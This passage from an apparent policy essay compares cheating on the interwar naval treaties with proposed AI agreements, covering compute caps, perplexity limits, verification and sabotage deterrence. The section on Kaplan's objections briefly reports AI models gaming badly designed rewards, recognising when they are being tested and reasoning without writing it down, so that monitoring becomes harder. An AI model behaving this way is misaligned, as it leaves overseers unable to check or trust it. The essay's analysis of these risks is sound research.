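Kaufman (1990), in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era*, judged the treaties by their effect on American strategy. His later encyclopedia entry, *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*, sums up the debate without mentioning any overweight ships. He thinks the treaties made sense in the 1920s, when moderates governed Japan and relations were good, but became unrealistic once militarists had taken over. In his view, American restraint then tempted the Japanese navy into a race, though the building records give only mixed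 support for this. If Kaufman is right, perfect compliance would not have saved the treaties, because Japan could still withdraw lawfully, as it did.

Goldman took a more favourable view in 1994. She distinguished agreements that limit weapons as part of a wider political settlement from those that only limit weapons. The Washington conference was the first kind because it also replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance and produced a joint pledge on China. Kaufman writes that Goldman and others value the conference mainly for averting hostility between Britain and the United States. Two navies that no longer expect to fight each other can tolerate much uncertainty about each other's ships, as the long quarrel over gun elevation showed.

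Japan's cruisers offer a rough test of Goldman's distinction. If a political settlement encourages compliance, Japan should have cheated less in the 1920s than in the 1930s, when the settlement was failing. To some extent it did, since most of the *Nachi*'s excess weight was accidental, whereas the *Mogami*'s declared weight was false from the start. But the staff also deliberately overloaded the *Nachi*, even though relations with Washington were then at their best. The settlement between governments evidently did not restrain the officers who set the ships' requirements.

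Joseph Maiolo argues that admirals in rival navies shared a professional understanding of what sea power was and how a future war at sea would go, and that this made the treaties workable. Rivals can agree on a ratio of battleships more easily if they all already believe that battleships decide wars. Even in late August 1939, days before the war, Admiralty officials considered keeping parts of the treaty system if Britain had to fight Germany, but concluded that too little could be saved.

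Maiolo's explanation fits the pattern of compliance better than the theories about imposed treaties or dictatorships. All the navies wanted to avoid a race in numbers that could ruin them, so they mostly kept to the limits on numbers. Each also wanted its own ships to be the best of their type, and three of them broke the limits on size. Their shared belief in the value of a strong battleship gave them as much reason to cheat on their own battleships as to limit everyone's. Maiolo's explanation does not show why Britain, France and the United States cheated so much less.

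### What the Uppsala data measure

All these scholars chose their cases by hand. A research group at Uppsala University in Sweden has tried to be more systematic. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817. The group first released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later, and it now covers 128 agreements. In April 2026 about 60 people spent two days analysing it at an event on arms control and AI governance, and several teams published short studies.

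Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted all 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the first level, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, states can only raise concerns with one another, and at the fourth there is no oversight. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements, or about 50, are at the fourth level. Wan and colleagues do not say where they put the naval treaties, but by their definitions the treaties belong at the second level, because governments declared their own ships and no independent body checked the declarations.

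Two other teams looked at who does the inspecting. They used 99 inspection arrangements dating from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, give percentages that correspond to these counts:

| Who inspects | Agreements between two states | Agreements among several states |
|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An international body | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) |
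| Total | 61 | 38 |

American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, an example of treaty parties inspecting each other. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari attribute the choice between mutual inspection and a neutral body to the difficulty of coordination. Two governments can arrange mutual visits, but for many governments a single neutral body is simpler, and its findings are harder to dismiss as political. On this reasoning, the Washington treaty, which had five parties, could as easily have been inspected by an international body as by visiting officers.

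Andersson Sundén and colleagues also counted ten clauses that forbid interference with another country's own means of observation, such as satellites, and seven that forbid concealment. All are in agreements between two states. The naval treaties had nothing similar, so a government bound by them could legally keep attachés out of its shipyards or screen a slipway from view.

The naval treaties are not among the 99 arrangements, because they had no inspectors and ended twenty years before the earliest arrangement in the data. The Versailles control commissions are also too early to be included. Schwab's *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms* uses a sample that starts in 1963, so it leaves out the naval treaties too. The figures on inspectors therefore describe the nuclear age, when the largest powers had assured retaliation, and they may not hold for countries without it.

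The naval case fits poorly with one of Wan and colleagues' conclusions, that the most durable verification arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. The navies had a great deal to lose, since they could lose a war in one battle, and they had no reliable way to learn a foreign ship's weight. Yet they apparently never considered inspectors, perhaps because they trusted their attachés.

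More fundamentally, these studies record what treaties provided for, not whether the parties complied. The same is true of *Trust but Quantify*, in which Miars, Riley and colleagues score the strength of verification in 31 agreements on six features, including how deep inspectors' access goes and how independent they are. Readers can adjust the weight of each feature and see how the rankings change. Parties can still break a treaty that scores well on all six, so the scores cannot confirm or refute Burns and Urquidi's finding that supervision and compliance were unrelated.

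Testing that finding would require adding compliance to the database, which would first require settling the old argument about definitions. For the Washington treaty, the compliance rate would be zero if the unit were the treaty, since at least one party broke it. It would be 60 percent if the unit were the country, since Japan and Italy broke the treaty and the other three parties did not. It would be higher still if the unit were the warship, since most of the ships the five navies kept or built were within the limits.

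## How far the naval case applies to AI agreements

No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may be, but people debating whether to have one already cite past cheating on arms limits. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, advises talking to China about AI but signing nothing. It appeared the week before a summit between presidents Trump and Xi. It cites the Washington treaty as a case of a country leaving lawfully and building what it likes while its former partners are still organised around the old limits. For secret cheating, it cites the Soviet Union, which built up a vast biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban.

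Japan could have served as both examples, since it had misdeclared its cruisers for years before it gave notice. The commentary also dates Japan's unrestricted construction from 1934, but the limits bound it until the end of 1936. The United States had two years' warning and spare shipyards but was slow to use either. That history is a better argument for acting on a warning than for refusing to sign. But a two-year notice period would give much less protection in an AI treaty, because AI companies now release several new models a year.

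In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) predict that China would sign an AI treaty intending to break it. They argue that American companies would comply because American courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China also trails in the most capable models and in the chips to run them, so it would gain from anything that slowed the leader. Their precedents are Germany under Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. The naval treaties would be a better precedent, because rivals negotiated them freely and none of the parties had assured retaliation.

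The naval record partly supports the prediction. The three navies that cheated belonged to the countries that most wanted to change the balance of power, but they cheated much more on the weight of their ships than on the number. This suggests that which violations China could hide matters at least as much as its intentions.

Supporters of limits on AI cite the 1922 Washington treaty as a model. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the danger of AI smarter than people, has a draft treaty with a note that the Washington treaty named the ships each navy had to scrap. Developers train an AI model by having thousands of chips adjust its internal numbers until it predicts text well. The draft would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, by banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any later round of training on an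 existing model above 10²³.

A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to tell an international agency first, hand over the training code and give its staff supervised access to the data. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. If it did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. No navy between the wars accepted nearly this much inspection. The note takes only the idea of being specific from 1922, and even that carries over imperfectly, because an attaché could look for a condemned battleship at its mooring, while a trained model is a file that its owner can copy.

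### A lead that might last

Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to stop training. He argues that even this makes sense only while both expect a lead in AI to be temporary. He therefore calls the comparison with earlier arms control "methodological, not strategic". Some of the nuclear treaties depended partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable and would stay so. A country that could win an AI race permanently would not have that reason for restraint, and verification cannot give it one.

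A fleet could lose a war in a day, but a navy that was ahead in 1930 could not use its lead to stay ahead, because a cruiser built over the treaty's weight limit did not help anyone design the next one. An AI system might help design the next one, which could let a developer that is ahead stay ahead. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

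Suppose one country is two months ahead of its rival, and its better models make its research 20 percent faster. In a year it makes 14.4 months of progress to the rival's 12, so its lead grows to 4.4 months. If instead research speeds are equal and the rival can copy half of the leader's advantage in a year, the lead shrinks to one month. A treaty can work despite a good deal of cheating in the second case, but very little in the first.

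How large a violation is tolerable also depends on what the limit is for. The naval treaties preserved a balance between rivals. The limits that AI companies have proposed are meant mainly to stop anyone, including the companies themselves, from building systems that people cannot monitor or control. Exceeding such a limit by 20 percent matters if it makes a model dangerous, whether or not a rival falls behind. The naval record offers little guidance on that risk because warships, except for the top-heavy ones, did not endanger the navies that owned them.

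### Tonnage and training compute

| | Naval treaties | Nuclear treaties | A cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | Ships, tons and gun calibre | Missiles, warheads and missile defences | Operations in one training run |
| How quality escapes it | Better torpedoes and crews; tons hidden by a false draught | More accurate missiles | Better training methods |
| What outsiders can see | Number of ships, length and beam | Silos and airfields | Data centres and their power supply, but not what the chips compute |
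| Time needed to answer a violation | About three years for a capital ship | Years, with submarines at sea meanwhile | Weeks or months, given enough chips |
| Backstop | Shipyards and distance | Assured retaliation | None that is assured |

Most proposals for AI agreements count training compute, which resembles naval tonnage. Both measure a costly physical input that is hard to hide in bulk, and both are loose guides to strength. The R Street Institute commentary denies that AI has any equivalent of tonnage, because nobody can count a model's parameters in a way that tracks what it can do. That is a fair objection to counting parameters, which are much less like tonnage than compute is.

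A low cap on training compute is harder to police than a high one, because a run that breaks it can use few enough chips to escape notice. For a rough estimate, suppose one chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what the best chips manage in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take 100,000 chips about twelve days, or 10,000 chips about four months. A run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ would take 1,000 chips about twelve days. A site with 100,000 chips is a major industrial facility, while 1,000 chips would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre.

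Compute is a worse guide to strength than tonnage was, because training methods improve so quickly. California and New York both set the threshold in their AI laws at 10²⁶ training operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese press report, adds that since June Anthropic has wanted regulators to start at 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because the company thinks it trains more efficiently.

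backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on watching large clusters of chips. A reply there pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. That is right, and it weakens the conclusion a little. But a treaty that caught only the very largest runs would still miss several models that were near the front of the field a few months earlier.

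Naval architects never faced change as rapid as that in AI training. The *Hood*, finished in 1920, and the *Bismarck*, finished in 1940, were of similar weight and carried the same number of 15-inch guns. The *Bismarck* was the better ship, but nobody could have built its equal on a third of the tonnage. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer can match an existing model a year later with a third of the compute. The draft treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, in a little over four years a run under the cap could produce what now takes 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times as many. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would take two years. The draft lets a technical secretariat change the threshold, which is wise because amendment by mutual agreement, as in the Washington treaty, would be far too slow.

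### What a 20 percent overrun is worth

Rising efficiency makes a cap leak, but it also gives a way to say how much a violation is worth. Let *g* be the factor by which efficiency grows in a year, and let a cheat exceed the cap by a fraction *x*. An honest rival catches up with any one of the cheat's models once better methods have made up for the missing compute, which takes

*t* = ln(1 + *x*) ÷ ln *g* years

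If efficiency triples yearly, a 20 percent overrun puts the cheat about two months ahead (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.166 years). It keeps that lead as long as it continues to overrun by 20 percent and both sides improve their methods equally fast.

| Overrun | Efficiency triples yearly | Rises tenfold | Rises sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2 months | 4 weeks | 16 days |
| Double the cap | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
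| Ten times the cap | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |

Efficiency was commonly estimated to have tripled for the years before 2025, and later estimates have gone above tenfold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates efficiency by comparing the trend in models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, and working out how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. If one developer makes up for poor methods with enormous amounts of compute, the next developer to match its model looks remarkably efficient.

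The newest data suggest that a modest overrun is now worth less than two months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used OpenAI's published figures for loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026.

By an old rule of thumb, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so 20 percent more compute lowers loss by about 0.9 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761, that is a reduction of 0.007. At the recent pace, OpenAI makes that much progress in sixteen days, which corresponds to the sixtyfold column in the table.

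Sixteen days is probably too short. OpenAI's recent progress came partly from using more compute, which a rival respecting the cap could not do. The rule of thumb came from much weaker models, and OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain also found that broader measures of capability had not sped up nearly as much, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A range of two weeks to two months seems reasonable.

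A larger violation, such as a run at ten times the cap, would be worth at least half a year at every rate in the table, and two years at the slowest. In the naval models, too, an extra ship mattered far more than a little extra weight. Inspectors of a compute cap could tolerate a run that went somewhat over, as long as they were confident of finding a large hidden one.

### Perplexity as the limit

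Because compute is a loose guide to capability, OpenAI has proposed limiting a more direct measure, a model's loss. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.761 is a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

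OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case for this measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expected further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732. At the pace that Cotra and Denain calculated, OpenAI would enter that range in about two and a half months and leave it in four. By comparison, the Washington conference alone lasted almost three months.

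Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that developers should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Washington treaty also lacked inspectors and penalties, but it set numerical limits.

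Comparing two companies' loss figures would first require a common measure, as standard displacement was for warships. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token. If its developer splits the same text into 20 percent more tokens and the model predicts the whole text equally well, the loss per token falls to 0.75. Measuring loss per character would fix this. The companies would also have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

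They are a long way from that now. In November Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's measure, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's loss on OpenAI's measure. Yet the two models were close in ability. 机器之心 reports that Fable scored 179.4 and Astra 176.4 on a scale that Anthropic uses to combine many tests, and Anthropic had tested its own model under more favourable conditions.

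### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss figures and a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His first objection is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. 机器之心 gives the figures that Kaplan used:

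| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the considerably more capable o3. It would have been like weighing the *Mogami* before its guns had been chosen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though its models improved greatly. The objection is hard to answer, and Pachocki himself had listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties.

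Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily distort the loss figure. Some training choices worsen the loss without making the product less capable, and since customers do not pay for low loss, a worse figure costs the company almost nothing. A broad capability score is harder to lower, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Germany had to lie about the *Bismarck*'s draught, and an inspection in dry dock could have exposed the lie. A developer that chose a training method that happened to worsen its loss might not have to lie at all, and an inspector would have to prove the developer's motive.

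Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also worry about distortion. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down. They also think it would be harder to game than a rule that lets a company proceed once it has written a convincing argument that its model is safe.

The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers into more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. A badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody wanted. Anthropic gave four of its models similar training after pretraining, then ran automated tests for bad behaviour. The score, where lower is better, fell steadily from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this result preliminary because the largest model was also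 the best at noticing that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepted that this was happening.

Limiting one measure can shift competition to another, as happened in the 1920s when a limit on battleships moved the competition into cruisers. Countries can respond by adding limits, as the naval powers did in 1930. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and also track capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI, and people's ability to monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as performance. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they also give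 governments more grounds to dispute whether anyone has broken the agreement.

### Checking without giving away secrets

Data centres are the part of AI development that outsiders can see most easily. Like ships on a slipway, they are large and take a long time to build. But a cluster of chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next, and look the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this problem with the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. A banned Soviet missile looked identical to a permitted one, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no such test, and methods for reading a model's internal workings are not yet good enough to settle a dispute.

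Dodge and Hochberg think AI agreements are hopeless because the same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this part of their article.) They say that neither chips nor electricity can be inspected or capped, yet they propose strict export controls to deny China advanced chips. A government that can track chips well enough to stop their export has already done some of the work of verifying a cap. The smuggling and foreign cloud access they describe are serious problems for both export controls and a cap.

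With the developer's cooperation, an auditor could detect cheating much better than a naval attaché could. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log what all their chips are doing, and think that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to mislead. If the same accuracy applied to a training cap, an undetected overrun of 6 percent would equal about nineteen days of efficiency gains when efficiency triples yearly. However, no hostile government has tested this design, and it covers only chips the auditors know about, so someone would still have to look for others.

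AI companies may be more willing to accept inspectors than navies were. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. A San Francisco company seems much more likely to admit an evaluator from the same city than rival governments are to admit each other's inspectors.

The main obstacle is how much inspectors could learn, as Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control would predict. Daley describes how this problem might get worse over time. An inspector who checks how a cluster is used may also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and how a company organises its research. If the country restricts the data for that reason, its rival becomes less certain of its compliance and asks for more data. Better AI tools help the inspector find violations,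 but they also help the inspector draw conclusions from data that seemed harmless when the country handed it over. Navies kept armour thickness out of the 1936 information exchange for much the same reason.

Daley proposes designing the checks so that the inspected country can verify what they reveal. For example, a chip might produce a cryptographic proof that a run stayed below the limit without disclosing how the run worked. He thinks no one has yet shown that this can work against a determined state. Pachocki admitted that even OpenAI's voluntary publication of its loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company, and McCandlish said the same of Anthropic's disclosure of its compute.

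### Answering a violation in time

A forbidden battleship gave its builder a lead that lasted only as long as rivals took to notice and respond. The same applies to training runs. If a run takes three months and a rival notices it after one, the rival can finish a month behind, provided it already has the chips and knows the methods. But training a model is so much faster than building a battleship that ordinary diplomacy would be too slow to respond. In 1938, the naval powers needed almost five months to agree on a response to Japan's silence. In that time, 100,000 chips could complete a dozen runs of 10²⁶ operations.

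A model is also harder to take back than a ship. If an inspector discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, the discovery "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious run, and penalties that can start small, such as closer inspection or a loss of access to markets. The naval treaties offered no response between a complaint and an enlarged building programme, which is partly why Britain took no action over the *Gorizia*.

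*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a possible substitute for assured retaliation, a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, a state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but saboteurs have to act before the project succeeds rather than retaliate afterwards, so they need to find it in time.

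A threat of sabotage, unlike assured retaliation, depends on good intelligence. It is most credible against a few huge data centres, which are also the easiest to verify, and least credible against small or dispersed ones. It also makes false alarms dangerous. For years the United States mistook harbours and sugar mills on Japan's islands for forbidden bases. If its policy had been to attack such bases on suspicion, that mistake might have started a war.

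The threat of sabotage could still discourage a government from openly rushing to gain dominance, and it gives both sides a reason to prefer a treaty that reassures them. But a government that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide and scatter its data centres, which would make the treaty harder to verify.

### How strict the standard should be

Nitze's test for nuclear treaties was whether a significant violation could be detected in time to respond. The same test would be much more demanding for AI. Governments may have only weeks to respond, and AI has no equivalent of the missile submarines whose assured retaliation would make cheating worthless in the meantime. If leads compound, a modest violation that inspectors dismissed could also become significant later. A cautious government would therefore want to catch smaller violations, and catch them earlier, than it did with missiles.

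A treaty can tolerate some cheating if the parties plan for it. If inspectors might miss a 20 percent overrun, the parties can set the cap 17 percent below the level that worries them, so that a cheat who exceeds the cap by 20 percent only reaches that level. With efficiency tripling every year, however, better methods would use up this margin in two months. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would require a new negotiation unless they had agreed on a schedule in advance, as the Washington powers did for replacing their battleships.

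The strongest reason to accept a looser standard is that leads in AI have so far been short. The three-point gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best released models in November was smaller than Anthropic's gain between June and August, and neither company has been able to turn such a gap into lasting dominance. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models, and that major American companies were offering R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025. They draw a different conclusion from this evidence, but if followers can copy that well, a two-month lead gives little advantage.

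This evidence comes from years when people still did most AI research, and from leads of months between companies that were not trying to disable one another. A longer lead, or one held by a government, might therefore last. The Uppsala data on past agreements also cannot show how much inspection would be enough, because the agreements that included inspection date from the nuclear age.

A standard that is too strict may also prevent a treaty. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not scientific results. The two sides also disagreed about other things. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, the ones that inspectors would have had to check, and both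 countries kept testing underground for decades.
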